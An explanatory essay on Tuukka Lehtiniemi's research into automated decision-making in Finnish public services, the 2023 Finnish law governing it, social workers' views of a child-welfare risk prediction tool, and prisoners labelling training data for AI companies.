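# Tuukka Lehtiniemi on automation in work and public services, and how to govern it

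## Lehtiniemi's approach and his survey of automated public services in Finland

Tuukka Lehtiniemi is an economic sociologist at the University of Helsinki who studies how companies and public authorities use data and software to make decisions about people. He held expert posts in the Finnish public sector before he became a researcher. He has also worked at Aalto University and had a fellowship at the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society in Berlin in 2018. His University of Turku publication list includes his 2020 dissertation, *Imagining the data economy*. His broader interest is how people's ideas about the economy shape the uses they invent for new technology.

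Lehtiniemi has done much of his work with Minna Ruckenstein, an anthropologist and former journalist who is professor of Emerging Technologies in Society at Helsinki, according to Data School's profile, *Minna Ruckenstein*. They start from the idea of an algorithmic system, an arrangement of people, code, data and organisational routines that together produce an output or decision. Two offices could run the same program but treat people quite differently because a clerk in one of them reads every output before it goes out. Finding out whether the system does harm therefore requires studying the office as well as the code.

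Automated decision-making, or ADM, is the use of software to make all or part of a decision about a person. It is fully automated when no human takes part and partially automated when one does. Ruckenstein and Lehtiniemi (2020), in *Automating Society Report 2020*, treat ADM as a framework that includes the decision model and the political, economic and organisational setting in which it is used. They also think full automation differs in kind from the partial automation that came before it, when Finnish agencies used ordinary software for decades to speed up parts of their work. Finnish law holds officials personally responsible for their decisions, so it becomes unclear who is responsible when no human takes part.

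### What kind of study this is

*Automating Society* is a series of country surveys from AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that monitors automated decisions. For the Finland chapter, Ruckenstein and Lehtiniemi worked mostly from agencies' strategies and press releases, rulings by legal supervisors, parliamentary papers, news stories and company statements. For one case, they also drew on University of Helsinki researchers who had followed a system as a company introduced it.

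A survey like this can show what agencies were building, what they promised and what the law allowed, and it can reveal promises that weren't kept. It can't show what share of Finnish decisions are automated, because the authors chose interesting cases instead of taking a sample. They also didn't measure effects on citizens, and they give no error rates or comparison of people assessed by software with people assessed by officials. They infer harm to the public from how a system works.

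### Taxes, benefits and permits

The Finnish Tax Administration had gone furthest. By its own account, software alone made more than 80% of its tax decisions, and a ban on automation would have forced it to hire over 2,000 people. The second figure deserves some caution, since the agency had an interest in making a ban look expensive. Maija Sakslin, the Deputy Parliamentary Ombudsperson, who checks whether authorities obey the law, looked into the process after complaints about mistakes. Ruckenstein and Velkova (2019) reported in *Automating Society 2019* that her early concerns were practical. The automated letters listed only general service numbers, and the decisions came without reasons. Taxpayers who called reached a public servant who had played no part in the decision and knew no details of it.

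In November 2019 Sakslin found the procedures unlawful, whether or not the assessments they produced were correct. The agency had relied on general tax legislation, while the constitution required an unambiguous legal basis stating which matters a machine may settle. The agency had also named a "process owner" for each automated process and treated that person as responsible for every decision it produced. Sakslin thought this too indirect, because it left the personal liability of individual officials unclear. She also held that taxpayers have a right to know when software has handled their case. She did not order the agency to stop the procedures.

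Kela, the agency that pays out about €15.5 billion in benefits a year, faced a similar inquiry. The Chancellor of Justice, another supervisor of legality, noticed that Kela had issued tens of thousands of automated unemployment benefit decisions without naming anyone who could explain them.

Migri, the immigration service, was still at the planning stage. It made 104,000 decisions in 2019 and could not keep up. Before it introduced chatbots in May 2018, its staff answered only about 20% of calls. Afterwards the share rose to around 80%, because many callers had routine questions. Migri proposed that software alone could grant straightforward applications, but a person would handle every refusal and every case that needed judgement. That ruled out full automation for asylum claims, though software could still do some of the steps.

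Automating only positive decisions would still have left room to automate a large part of Migri's work. About 71,000 of the 2019 decisions concerned residence permits, and 87% of those were positive. Another 12,000 or so concerned citizenship, with a similar share of approvals. Together that comes to roughly 72,000 approvals, or about 70% of all Migri's decisions. This is an upper limit on what could be automated, since many approvals need some judgement. Parliament's Constitutional Law Committee objected to the enabling bill on grounds of good governance and officials' responsibility, and said it would prefer one general law to a separate law for each authority.

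### Predicting risks and recommending services

In 2018 Eksote, the social and health care district of South Karelia, announced a model, built with the Finnish firm Avaintec, to predict problems among children and young people. Its developers first defined the outcomes they wanted to prevent: low grades, school discipline, heavy absence, being taken into custody, admission to psychiatric care and substance abuse. They then combined records from maternity clinics, kindergartens, schools, health care and social services, and searched for anything that correlated with those outcomes. They found 1,340 risk factors, including bad teeth, parents who missed maternity clinic appointments and siblings who bullied other children.

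The developers hoped for an alarm that would sound when a particular child crossed a threshold, but Finnish law didn't allow it. Researchers may combine records across branches of government if the individuals can't be identified, but an authority may not do so continuously for named children. Eksote was left with a list of warning signs. Ruckenstein and Lehtiniemi are unimpressed by it, because an experienced social worker already knows that neglected hygiene and missed appointments sometimes, but not always, come before worse trouble.

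A year later Eksote and the Japanese company Fujitsu built a similar model for social exclusion among young adults. Fujitsu reported in a press release that the model identified about 90% of those at risk. That figure means little without knowing how many young people the model would wrongly flag, since a model that flagged everyone would identify all of those at risk.

AuroraAI, a programme of the Ministry of Finance, was meant to use software to detect "life events", such as a move to a new city, retirement or the loss of a job, and suggest matching public and private services. The idea began in 2017 as a digital assistant for citizens and became vaguer as it expanded. Its promoters called it "a nanny" and "a good guardian". Ruckenstein and Lehtiniemi asked what such a recommender would optimise. It could aim at more use of services, lower costs or people's well-being, and these goals conflict.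 They also asked who would decide which suggestions were acceptable. For example, few people would welcome being offered divorce services because their household met statistical criteria.

The AuroraAI programme ran from January 2020 to December 2022, and accounts of its results differ. In the ministry's final report, *Kansallisen tekoälyohjelma AuroraAI:n (AuroraAI-ohjelma) loppuraportti*, Ruostetsaari (2023) puts spending at €9.7 million out of a budget of €11.2 million. He lists a working recommendation engine among the results, with its source code published and a state agency in charge of upkeep. But Aaro Tupasela, who sat on the programme's ethics board, writes in *Re-enchanted by AuroraAI* that the programme never produced an AI system that anyone could test.

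The two can probably both be right about different things. A component that matches services to a user's stated needs does much less than a system that reads state records and anticipates events in a person's life. This fits the independent evaluation that Ruostetsaari summarises, which found that the programme left strong electronic identification out of its scope and that this may have made the results less useful to authorities. In early 2023 the state company that took over the chatbot and survey tools had orders from two customers, the police and the prison service. According to Tupasela, the more ambitious plans failed over questions much like those raised in 2020. Health care providers worried that an open marketplace might recommend crystal healing to cancer patients. The developers dropped a scheme to reward users for reaching personal goals because the state would have had to define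 a good life.

### A hiring tool and a discussion forum

The two private cases matter mainly because first impressions of them were wrong.

Digital Minds, a company founded by two Finnish psychologists, offered to assess job applicants by analysing their emails and social media posts. It used IBM's Watson software to score five personality traits. The 2019 survey reported that the company had between 10 and 20 corporate clients. Two AlgorithmWatch writers then warned about the product in Politico, and one of them, Nicolas Kayser-Bril, reported the company to Finland's Data Protection Ombudsperson. The Ombudsperson suspected a breach of the law on privacy at work and doubted that an applicant who needs a job can freely consent to an employer's contractor reading their emails.

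A reporter at the public broadcaster Yle then found that fewer than ten job seekers had agreed to the social media analysis and only one to the email analysis. The company had never used either in a recruitment, and it had very few actual clients. Its founders had experience of dozens of clients and thousands of assessments, but mostly using conventional methods. One founder now spoke of "a proof of concept", and the company soon withdrew the service.

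Suomi24, one of Finland's largest online forums, receives about 315,000 comments a month. Since 2017 it has used a moderation model that the company Utopia Analytics trained on human moderators' past removal decisions. The model accepts or rejects each post and passes borderline ones to a person. Soon after it went live, harmless messages began to disappear. Some users suspected an attack on free speech, and others blamed a deranged AI. Ruckenstein and Lehtiniemi say the probable cause was a set of ordinary bugs in the forum's own software, but they publish no logs that would confirm this. The forum's staff restored messages and explained to users how they divided the work between people and the model. Lehtiniemi returned to this kind of repair work in *Repairing (with) Algorithmic Systems* (Lehtiniemi and Tarkkala, 2025).

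Ruckenstein and Lehtiniemi conclude from these cases that the most important information about a system is in its details, which are often laborious to uncover. Companies exaggerate when they want to sell, and critics who believe the sales material will end up attacking a product that hardly exists or blaming a model for a fault somewhere else. The Digital Minds case also shows that who is responsible depends on the details of a workflow. The company maintained that it only automated an assessment and that employers made the decision. Whether that description is fair depends on what an employer does with the score, which nobody could learn by inspecting the code.

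That seems right. Their advice on how to get the details is more doubtful. They want a culture of openness in which developers join the debate and don't feel under attack. But the Digital Minds figures came out after a complaint to a regulator and a journalist's inquiries, and the facts about tax automation came out because an ombudsperson had the power to demand them. Suomi24 is the only case where a company volunteered an explanation, and it did so after its users had started protesting.

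### Does prediction breed distrust?

The chapter's most ambitious argument concerns systems like Eksote's. Such a model searches the records of individuals and their families for signs of a social problem, such as young people dropping out of school and work, and produces a list of features of children and parents. The list can't include underfunded schools or a shortage of jobs, because they aren't in the data. An official who acts on the list will therefore intervene in a family. If that official can also take a child into custody, an offer of help may turn into a sanction. Ruckenstein and Lehtiniemi fear that monitoring of this kind could weaken social cohesion and "generate a culture of distrust". They defend the laws that restrict such monitoring as boundaries on data use, and reject the view that these laws are simply obstacles.

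The point about individuals is well supported because it follows from the model's inputs. The claim about distrust is a prediction. A parent who learns that a missed appointment counts against the family might, for example, start to avoid the clinic. But Eksote never ran its model on identifiable children, so there was no reaction to observe, and the authors present the claim as a possibility. Lehtiniemi later interviewed social workers who had tested a risk prediction tool, which gives firmer ground for judging how such tools fit into the work.

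Going without automation can also cause harm, which an assessment of only the software's dangers would miss. In *Between algorithmic and analogue harms*, Malik and Lepinkäinen (2022) return to Migri to examine this kind of harm. Migri had had a backlog since the refugee crisis of 2015, and many asylum seekers had waited years in what they call bureaucratic limbo. Constitutional objections held up the automation that might have shortened the wait. Malik and Lepinkäinen conclude that applicants most likely escaped the harms of a premature system, but also lost a possible remedy for the "analogue" harms of slow manual work.

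The criticism is fair, because Ruckenstein and Lehtiniemi mention the anguish that long waits cause but leave it out of their conclusions. One weakness is that asylum seekers could have gained only indirectly from automation, since Migri had already said that it would not fully automate asylum decisions. They could have benefited from partial automation, or from officials whom software had freed from student permits and citizenship cases. How much they would have gained is unknown, because Malik and Lepinkäinen also worked from policy and legal documents and measured no waiting times. The argument applies poorly to Eksote, because people who apply for a permit want an answer and benefit from a faster approval, while families on a risk list have not asked for anything.

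### The law of 2023 and what it leaves out

Finland now has the general law that the Constitutional Law Committee wanted, in the form of two amending acts in force since 1 May 2023. One of them, *Lag om ändring av förvaltningslagen* (2023), adds a chapter on automated decisions to the Administrative Procedure Act. An authority may let software close a case only if nothing in the case calls for individual judgement, or if an official has already made that judgement. The software must follow rules that a person wrote in advance. The individual must be able to demand a free review, which software may not decide. The review requirement does not apply when the authority grants what the person asked for and nobody else is affected. Every automated decision must state that it is one.

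The other act, *Lag om ändring av lagen om informationshantering inom den offentliga förvaltningen* (2023), deals with the organisation behind the software. Before an authority switches a system on, it must:

- document the rules clearly enough to show that they are lawful and do not discriminate;
- record who approved them and who is responsible for quality and errors;
- issue a formal decision to deploy the system and publish it on its website.

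For at least five years after each case, the authority must be able to show which rules the software applied and where a human took part. Staff who do this work are subject to the same criminal liability as public officials.

The acts address each of the objections in Sakslin's ruling. They provide an explicit legal basis, make named people answerable for the rules, and give taxpayers notice. The complaint about Kela turned out less well for citizens. Finnish decisions must normally name a person who can give further information, and the lack of such a person caught the Chancellor's attention. The new law exempts automated decisions from that requirement. Citizens instead get the authority's contact details in the published deployment decision.

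Lepinkäinen and Malik (2022) write in *Discourses on AI and Regulation of Automated Decision-Making* that constitutional limits "halted" automated decisions until a law was ready. That describes Migri's plans well enough, but older systems evidently kept running, since the acts gave authorities 18 months to make procedures already in use comply.

The Finnish Immigration Service (Migri) has since introduced automated decisions. Its *Criteria for automated decisions* covers first student permits from October 2023, renewals of permanent residence cards and citizenship from spring 2024, and the registration of EU workers and students from November 2024. Applicants qualify for an automated decision only if they meet every requirement and need no individual assessment, so the 2019 plan is largely unchanged. The many exclusions for student permits include anyone whose family member applies at the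 same time, anyone who chose Swedish as the language of contact, and anyone who has ever applied for international protection. The people Malik and Lepinkäinen worried about still have to wait for a human to decide their applications.

The law applies only when software closes a case and no person reviews and approves the result. At the Finnish Patent and Registration Office (PRH), software also drafts decisions that an official checks and finalises, and PRH points out that this does not count as automated decision-making under the act. A list of risk factors or a service recommendation doesn't close a case either, so the chapter on automated decisions would not cover Eksote's model or AuroraAI, the two projects that troubled Ruckenstein and Lehtiniemi most. Other rules, such as those on combining personal data, have to govern those projects. The law is stricter on machine learning, at least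 in practice. Traficom, the transport and communications agency, uses no learning AI for its automated decisions, which fits the law's demand for rules that a person has written beforehand.

Two studies of the drafting process help explain this focus on the authorities' own procedures. In *Imaginaries of better administration* (Big Data & Society, 2023), Esko and Koulu found four social imaginaries in the process, meaning shared pictures of how society works and should work: an administration that is understandable, one that monitors itself, one that adapts and one that is responsible. All four took the authorities' point of view and served their need to legitimise automation they already had, while the citizen's perspective was missing. Lepinkäinen and Malik reached a similar result from statements that organisations submitted on the draft, which mostly presented AI as an improvement, an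 enabler, an inevitability or the equal of a human official, and only occasionally as a risk. The process did give citizens some protection, above all the free human review, but in the form that authorities and lawyers thought citizens needed.

The same gap exists in services that make recommendations rather than decisions. In *Digital skills won't save us if the problems stem from infrastructures*, Parviainen, Teräsahde, Alanen and colleagues (2026) studied how Finland's online employment services took their current form. They interviewed designers, project managers at IT companies, civil servants, programmers and politicians, who mostly saw the platforms as administrative tools for cutting expensive face-to-face meetings and collecting data to run the system. The researchers conclude that the services are a compromise between political, economic, legal and technical pressures rather than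 a response to job seekers' needs.

Parviainen and colleagues report that job seekers have almost no choice but to use the service. Some migrants can't use it without help, and people without online banking credentials may not be able to log in at all. It recommends jobs based on the skills people tick in their profiles, but the boxes may not fit what they can do. Some of the developers struggled to explain even the basics of how the recommendations worked. The researchers call this epistemic injustice, which means treating people unfairly as knowers. They argue that the service doesn't capture what job seekers know about themselves or let them understand what it does with them. This is a strong charge, and it's based on what the people who design and commission these services said, since the study didn't interview job seekers.

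## Interviews with social workers who tested a risk prediction tool

In 2021 a small team of Finnish child welfare caseworkers began testing software that predicted which children the authorities would later have to remove from home. Lehtiniemi (2024) reports what they and some of their colleagues told him about it in *Contextual social valences for artificial intelligence*. The article first appeared online in 2023 and doesn't name the organisation that ran the trial.

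The organisation provides health and social care for a region, and was interested in prediction partly for financial reasons. About 10% of the people who use Finnish care services account for around 80% of the costs, so it wanted to find these heavy users early. It built several models with an AI company, including one that predicted, months or more ahead, whether a child would need an emergency placement or custody (public care). Unlike Eksote's 2018 model, which had produced only a general list of warning signs, this one assessed named children.

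The caseworkers met families after someone had notified child welfare about a child, and asked the client for consent to use the tool. If the client agreed, the caseworker's usual information system showed whether the child's risk was elevated, yes or no, and listed the factors behind the result. The model used the health and social care records of the child and the parents, including diagnoses, prescriptions, test results and earlier notifications. It had no data on welfare benefits, which another authority handles. Caseworkers could decide what to do with the result.

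Lehtiniemi did 12 video interviews, nearly all with caseworkers, some before the trial and some after. Most lasted 60 to 90 minutes. During the first round of interviews he hadn't yet met the team that ran the trial, so the interviews can't show whether using the tool changed anyone's mind. He interviewed no clients, so families' views of the tool come from caseworkers' accounts.

He also noticed that people relied more on general talk about AI the further they were from the small group who had helped develop the tool. He left that talk aside because it wasn't his subject, so the specific expectations he describes come mostly from people who had worked with the tool. These expectations may be much less common among Finnish social workers in general.

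### What the caseworkers made of the tool

Information about a family piles up over the years in several systems, and nobody has time to find it all. Before the trial, caseworkers hoped the tool would help with this, and to some extent it did. One caseworker said it could bring up a parent's positive drug test when the notification was about something else, which made it possible to talk about substance use. But another, who was meeting a family about a child's behaviour, found years of the mother's health problems on the screen and saw no reason for them to be there.

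The caseworkers weren't very worried about wrong predictions. They thought that they produced the knowledge about a client and that the tool could at most help. If the software put a child in a risk group, they treated that as a fact about the software, and they could show the client the result and ask about it. One of them, whom Lehtiniemi calls Sonja, compared this to going through a bank statement with a client who has gambled the money away. The comparison makes the tool look more reliable than it is, because a bank statement records past spending, while a risk flag is a guess about the future.

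The social workers also objected to the model's assumption that families with similar records face similar risks. Social workers learn to consider a "person-in-situation", someone whose problems depend partly on the people and circumstances around them. Heidi pointed out that two children from the same family can cope completely differently, and Mikael noted that parents with a history of substance abuse sometimes recover. One caseworker, who prefers to meet clients without studying their files, felt the tool was "feeding my prejudice".

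A defender of the tool could rightly point out that a risk estimate allows for different outcomes among people with the same record. But the records contain little information about how well a particular child copes, so the model can't tell Heidi's two siblings apart. The study didn't compare caseworkers' judgement with the model's, so it doesn't show whether caseworkers can reliably make that distinction.

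The choice to predict custody caused the most trouble. Custody is rarely an immediate concern at a first assessment, and caseworkers can try many milder forms of support first. A caseworker called Leo said that when he asked one family for consent to use the tool, they were so furious that he and his colleagues considered calling security. The tool hadn't yet produced a prediction, so a more accurate model wouldn't have helped. Lina, a data analyst, thought the tool would be worth its price if it prevented even a few custody cases. Lehtiniemi argues that predicting the costliest harms makes sense for an organisation that wants to prevent them, but gives a caseworker little to discuss with a family now.

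Pesonen, Korpela and colleagues are more favourable in *Realizing the Value Potential of AI in Service Needs Assessment* (2023). They studied a Finnish pilot of prediction models in child welfare and mental health services, and Lehtiniemi cites their work for background on the organisation he studied. They found both helpful and hindering factors, but concluded that the information has great potential value. They also want more flexible use of health and social care registers, whereas Ruckenstein and Lehtiniemi defended in 2020 the legal limits on such use.

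### Why enthusiasts and critics resemble each other

Lehtiniemi uses the term "AI valence" for an expectation about what AI is worth and what it will do. He adapted the term from Fiore-Gartland and Neff, who studied what people in health and wellness communities expected of data. A valence can be generic, meaning it is the same everywhere, or contextual, meaning it comes from a particular field of work.

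Enthusiasts have a generic valence because they expect prediction to improve policing, finance and child welfare in much the same way. Lehtiniemi links this to a widely felt duty to know the future and act on it now. Machine learning appears to satisfy that duty because it finds combinations of features that accompanied bad outcomes in past records and looks for them in new cases. He thinks many critics are just as generic. They expect bias, errors and discrimination wherever someone uses a predictive model, and they too assume that AI is for prediction. He includes himself, since he began the study expecting to find those harms.

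This describes much public debate well, but it's a little hard on the critics. The caseworkers complained about prejudice and about people's pasts counting against them, much as critics had for years, and Lehtiniemi accepts that his findings partly confirm the critics' arguments. The caseworkers differed from the critics mainly in that they weren't concerned about errors.

The expectations of people who work in a field can also be mistaken. Zenkl's *The taming of sociodigital anticipations* reports on 23 interviews with counsellors at Austria's public employment service, who also wanted technology that leaves more room for the human part of the job. But they blamed earlier computer systems for taking that room away. We can learn a lot from their hopes about what was wrong with their work, but much less about whether AI would fix it.

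### Supporting an inquiry or delivering a verdict

Lehtiniemi recommends tools that help professionals find things out for themselves. In his view, the tool in the trial did the opposite, because it reduced a family's situation to a risk category and left out the conversations through which caseworkers come to understand it. He wants something "much more modest and mundane" that would give caseworkers information relevant to a client's present situation and help them talk about it. He didn't design or test such a tool.

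The distinction is useful, but it depends on how people use a tool as well as on its design. Sonja would have used a verdict to start a conversation. A search tool that puts a parent's old drug test at the top of the page reflects its designers' judgement about what matters, even though it looks like mere support.

Lehtiniemi also argues that errors matter less when a tool only plays a supporting role. If everything important still happens between the caseworker and the client, either of them can correct a wrong output or ignore it. Errors then make the tool less useful but don't lead to "life-changing injustices".

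As an invented example, suppose that 20 of 1,000 children are at risk, and that the tool flags 18 of them but also 98 of the other 980.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At risk | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Not at risk | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 116 | 884 | 1,000 |

The tool finds 90% of the children at risk and wrongly flags 10% of the others. Only 18 of its 116 flags, about 16%, are right, because only 2% of children are at risk. Still, a flag raises the chance that a child is at risk from 2% to about 16%.

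A caseworker with enough time could treat each flag as a reason to ask more questions. That would mean 98 unnecessary and perhaps unpleasant conversations, most of which would end there. If a hurried caseworker treats the flag as a finding, or a manager orders a full investigation of every flagged family, 98 families go through an investigation they didn't need. That is more than five for every family that did need one, though the model's errors are the same in both cases. The caseworker may also stop asking questions about children without a flag. This habit is easy to fall into because it is safe in 882 cases out of 884, but it will miss the other two children.

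Lehtiniemi's claim is right only if staff have the time and authority to disagree with the tool. He acknowledges that these caseworkers were under no pressure to follow it and weren't responsible for its errors, and that workers elsewhere report pressure to use tools whose limits they know well. Ballantyne, in *Artificial intelligence & social work*, is more pessimistic about human review. He points to automation bias, the tendency of people who supervise a machine to stop checking it, and to Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone", where staff take the blame for a system they hardly control.

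A risk prediction tool can cause harm without making an error or a decision. In the cases of the furious family and the mother whose medical history appeared on the screen, the caseworker remained in charge.

### A prediction tool that seems to have helped

Prediction looks better in a randomised trial from the United States than in the Finnish interviews. For *Better Together?* (2025), Grimon and Mills worked with a Colorado county where teams of about five social workers meet each weekday to decide which reports of maltreatment to investigate. For about half of the households, chosen at random, the team could see a score from 1 to 20 for a child's chance of going into foster care within two years. The trial covered 4,681 children.

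When teams had the score, children later did slightly better on an index of hospital visits that often go with maltreatment (0.05 standard deviations, p = 0.046). Admissions for injuries fell by 21%, but this just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.068). The researchers preregistered the parts of the index but not the index itself, and the trial belongs to a research programme that one of the tool's developers helps lead. The trial still provides much stronger evidence about what happens to children than any interview study could.

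The teams chose different children to investigate and discussed different things, but they didn't investigate more families overall or high-scoring children more often. Even the top score meant only a 48% predicted chance of foster care. The teams' notes mentioned siblings, custody and recent changes in the family more often, and the benefits were concentrated in complicated cases. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved the teams some of the effort of piecing together a family's history, so they could think harder about the new report.

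They also estimated what would happen if high scores automatically led to an investigation, a rule that Pittsburgh has used. They found no significant gain, because teams that could see the score were already choosing to investigate most of the high-scoring children who would otherwise have come to harm.

This supports Lehtiniemi's recommendation, since the score helped people who used it to guide their own thinking. But it also counts against his doubts about prediction, because the score was a forecast of a severe outcome, much like the one Finnish caseworkers found so awkward. The setting probably explains part of the difference. The Colorado teams looked at the score before anyone visited the family, so nobody had to mention foster care to an anxious parent. This timing also meant that families could not refuse or correct the record, and many never learned that anyone had reported them.

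American policy is moving further towards prediction. According to CAI's *Predictive analytics in child welfare*, a federal agency announced $6 million in grants in 2026 for child welfare authorities to test predictive tools.

### What social workers ask for, and what they are getting

British social workers answered much as the Finnish caseworkers did, but felt more strongly about prediction. *Reimagining AI in Social Work* (Wassall, Ashurst and colleagues, 2024) reports 13 interviews with frontline social workers, policy staff and academics, held in February and March 2023. All 13 opposed software that makes or guides decisions about people. One said that managers, police and health staff already share the big decisions, and that the small everyday ones are harder.

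Only five of the 13 participants worked on the front line, and four of those had little experience of AI at work. They were therefore mostly opposing something they hadn't used, whereas the Finnish caseworkers had tried a predictive tool and could dismiss it as unimportant. Wassall and colleagues recruited through a professional association and, like Lehtiniemi, interviewed no clients.

The interviewees did want help with paperwork and with finding things. Six suggested software that finds suitable services, such as counselling for 11-year-old boys who have lived with domestic abuse, from a provider that accepts referrals from the right borough. The interviewees disagreed about automatic transcription. Some thought it would save hours every week, while others feared that families would talk less freely if they knew a machine was recording every word.

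Language models can now do much of this work, but they make errors. Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) cite Lehtiniemi in *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* for the view that caseworkers want help building up knowledge about clients. They had Meta's Llama 3.1 read about 6,000 case notes from 100 cases at a Canadian child welfare agency and pick out those relevant to the goals in each family's plan. They compared its choices with their own, using a measure on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The model did worst on the complex cases where caseworkers would most want help. It scored 0.60 on the shortest cases, 0.40 on cases of 233 to 387 days and 0.47 on the longest ones.

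Some of Llama 3.1's mistakes were technical. For example, it failed to connect a hospital's initials with a goal about mental health treatment. The model dates from 2024, and current models would probably avoid many of these mistakes. Other cases had no clear answer. One family's plan called for a mediator between separated parents, and the caseworker reluctantly ended up mediating. The agency's own staff could see reasons for and against counting this as progress on the plan, so a better model couldn't have settled the matter.

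AI transcription tools have spread quickly in British social work. In 2025 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, interviewed 39 social workers and managers in 17 English and Scottish local authorities (CASCAIDr, 2026). Many reported that the tools saved time, but they differed widely on how accurate the tools were and who should check them, according to *Call for stronger governance of AI transcription in social work* (Eichler, 2026). Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks to people* reports that the institute also warned of bias and of invented statements in the notes. LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care* (2025) describes a separate test in which Google's Gemma model played down women's health problems compared with men's when it summarised social care case notes.

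These tools offer roughly the kind of support that social workers asked for, and none of them makes decisions about families. But their errors can go into the permanent record. A caseworker may read a false sentence years later without knowing where it came from, and a model like the one in the Finnish trial would treat it as part of the family's history.

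## Case study of prisoners labelling data for AI companies

The child welfare model in the Finnish trial learned from existing health and social care records. Other models need people to make examples for them, for instance by marking every company name in news articles. Data labour is human work like this, which produces the data AI systems learn from. Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri call it ghost work because it goes largely unnoticed.

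In March 2019 a Finnish company, Vainu, announced that prisoners were doing some of its data labelling. Lehtiniemi and Ruckenstein (2022) describe the arrangement in *Prisoners Training AI*, using interviews with prison officials and Vainu's representatives, and documents about the project. They also had permission to observe the work and interview people inside the prisons, but the pandemic prevented them from starting. The chapter therefore has no interviews with prisoners, and what it reports about them comes from prison officials and Vainu.

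### How the labelling worked

Vainu sells information about companies to businesses looking for customers. Its software turns financial statements, business news, websites and social media posts into orderly records. It has to identify what each name refers to, since "Nokia" in a Finnish text could be a town, a company or a phone. When the model couldn't identify something, the system sent the text to a person, who marked the words and chose the right type. The answer became a new example for training a better version of the model.

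Much of this ran automatically through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where people do very small paid tasks. Finnish texts were harder to label this way because the median worker there earns about two dollars an hour, and few Finns will work for that in a country with decent social benefits. Translating the texts into English first produced too many errors. Interns had done the labelling for a while, but they were few and worked in occasional batches, and Vainu wanted many people available at any moment.

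Vainu saw this as a problem of availability more than cost, but the two are hard to separate. A decent wage would presumably keep Finnish speakers on call, so the company was short of people willing to be on call for click-work pay.

Tuomas Rasila, one of Vainu's founders, thought of prisons because people there have a lot of time. The prison service liked the idea, partly because it had been losing simple jobs to countries with cheaper labour. Over 15 months, prisoners in three wards of two closed prisons, in Helsinki and Turku, highlighted names in different colours on special laptops. They also answered simple questions, such as whether an article was about a company acquisition, according to a prison official's slides available from the Council of Europe. Several prisoners answered each question, which made the data more reliable.

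Lehtiniemi and Ruckenstein put the number of prisoners at a few dozen. Rasila told The Verge in March 2019, when he was promoting the project, that it was just under 100. Fortune (2019) reported only 10 workstations, so the lower number is probably more accurate.

The prisoners' labels were better than those Vainu was used to getting from Mechanical Turk. Lehtiniemi and Ruckenstein call the prisoners "humans, not ghosts" because prison staff knew each of them and considered whether the work suited them. That was true inside the prison, but to Vainu the prisoners were as anonymous as workers on Mechanical Turk. The company saw only ID codes and said it had no interest in who was behind them.

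### What the work paid

Vainu paid the prison service for each task, at a price within the usual range for such work online. In late 2020, Vainu offered 0.36 dollars on Mechanical Turk for marking the organisations, people, places and job titles in one business article. The prisoners received an allowance of 4.62 euros a day, however many texts they finished. This was the higher of the two levels that the law sets for prison activities. They had no quota and typically worked no more than a few hours.

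If a working day lasted three hours, as it did in a later project, the allowance came to 1.54 euros an hour, or about 1.70 dollars. A Mechanical Turk worker would earn more than that by labelling five articles in an hour, so a prisoner who worked at least that fast earned less than the online rate, which is already very low for Finland. But prisoners don't pay for food or housing, and packing screws paid no better. Lehtiniemi and Ruckenstein don't give the total that Vainu paid, so it's unclear whether the prison service made money.

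### Whose hopes?

Lehtiniemi and Ruckenstein follow the anthropologist David Graeber in looking for value in what people are trying to achieve. They don't think money explains why the project mattered to the people who ran it. The prison officials were trying to prepare inmates for release. Finnish penal law has a "normality principle", which holds that prison conditions should be as close as possible to life outside, which includes using computers.

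Closed prisons hold repeat offenders and people who have committed very serious crimes, and many of them struggle with learning. In typical prison jobs, such as putting screws in boxes, you can "check your brain at the door", as one counsellor put it. Data labelling made prisoners read and concentrate. It also suited inmates who couldn't join a workshop. The project began in a women's ward of a mostly male prison, and officials thought it would also suit young prisoners and those in solitary confinement.

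The researchers heard more than once about a woman from an ethnic minority who had no experience with computers. She came to enjoy the news items and liked being able to say she had helped create AI, which sounded better than folding socks.

Lehtiniemi and Ruckenstein compare the prison work with what Brooke Erin Duffy calls aspirational labour. Duffy studied women who make online content, mostly without pay, in the hope of a later career. In the prisons, the hopes came mostly from people other than the prisoners. Rasila expected inmates to find the work empowering because he feels inspired when he does something useful. Officials made a professional judgement about what prisoners would need after release. Lehtiniemi and Ruckenstein acknowledge that the prisoners may or may not have shared these hopes.

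The chapter's best observation is that the project looked like a win for everyone involved, and that the exploitative side of data labour recedes when the goal is to improve the lives of people on the margins. That observation called for more care elsewhere in the chapter, because a good goal isn't evidence that anyone's life improved. The story about the woman and the computer came from people who wanted the project to continue, and the chapter doesn't follow any of the prisoners after release.

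Järveläinen and Rantanen's *Incarcerated People's Limitations of Digital Agency and Re-entry into Digitalised Society* (2026) is the closest thing to a test, although they didn't study labelling. They interviewed 12 women, some twice, in a closed prison where every cell has a laptop, and asked whether digitalisation makes it significantly easier to return to society and give up crime. The women disagreed in seven of the 15 interviews, had reservations in six and agreed in two. Those who disagreed said that digitalisation had no effect on whether people give up crime, and that they had limited access to digital services.

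The women viewed the prison more favourably as a place to learn skills for a crime-free life, with seven in favour, seven with reservations and one against. Computers in prison seem to help with practical matters but do little about crime. A few hours of data labelling would presumably have less effect than a laptop in every cell.

### How Vainu left

Vainu ended the pilot in the summer of 2020, although both sides had expected it to grow and the prison service had already trained supervisors in other prisons. Its new management team, which had no first-hand experience of the project, decided that it wasn't part of the core business. Officials tried to change the managers' minds, and even cited Lehtiniemi and Ruckenstein's research proposal as evidence of the project's value.

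Lehtiniemi and Ruckenstein conclude that companies eagerly start such projects with public help but don't reliably commit to them, and can't be held to account when they leave. They also think most companies have little imagination about automation and copy one another. The criticism about commitment is fair, since public employees had put in a lot of work and had no say in ending the project. The complaint about imagination sounds more like disappointment. It is normal for a start-up to drop a sideline during a pandemic. A prison service that wants steady work for inmates could ask for a notice period or find more than one customer.

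### The second company, Metroc

Metroc, which sells data about construction projects, became another customer for prison data labelling in 2022. Its founder, Jussi Virnala, knew the prison service from a summer traineeship at the Ministry of Justice. In *Development of artificial intelligence to be started in prisons*, the Prison and Probation Service of Finland announced a one-year pilot with 12 workstations in four prisons. Prisoners first learned the basics of the construction industry, then answered questions about documents, such as whether a text included an approved building permit. They got the same allowance as for other prison work.

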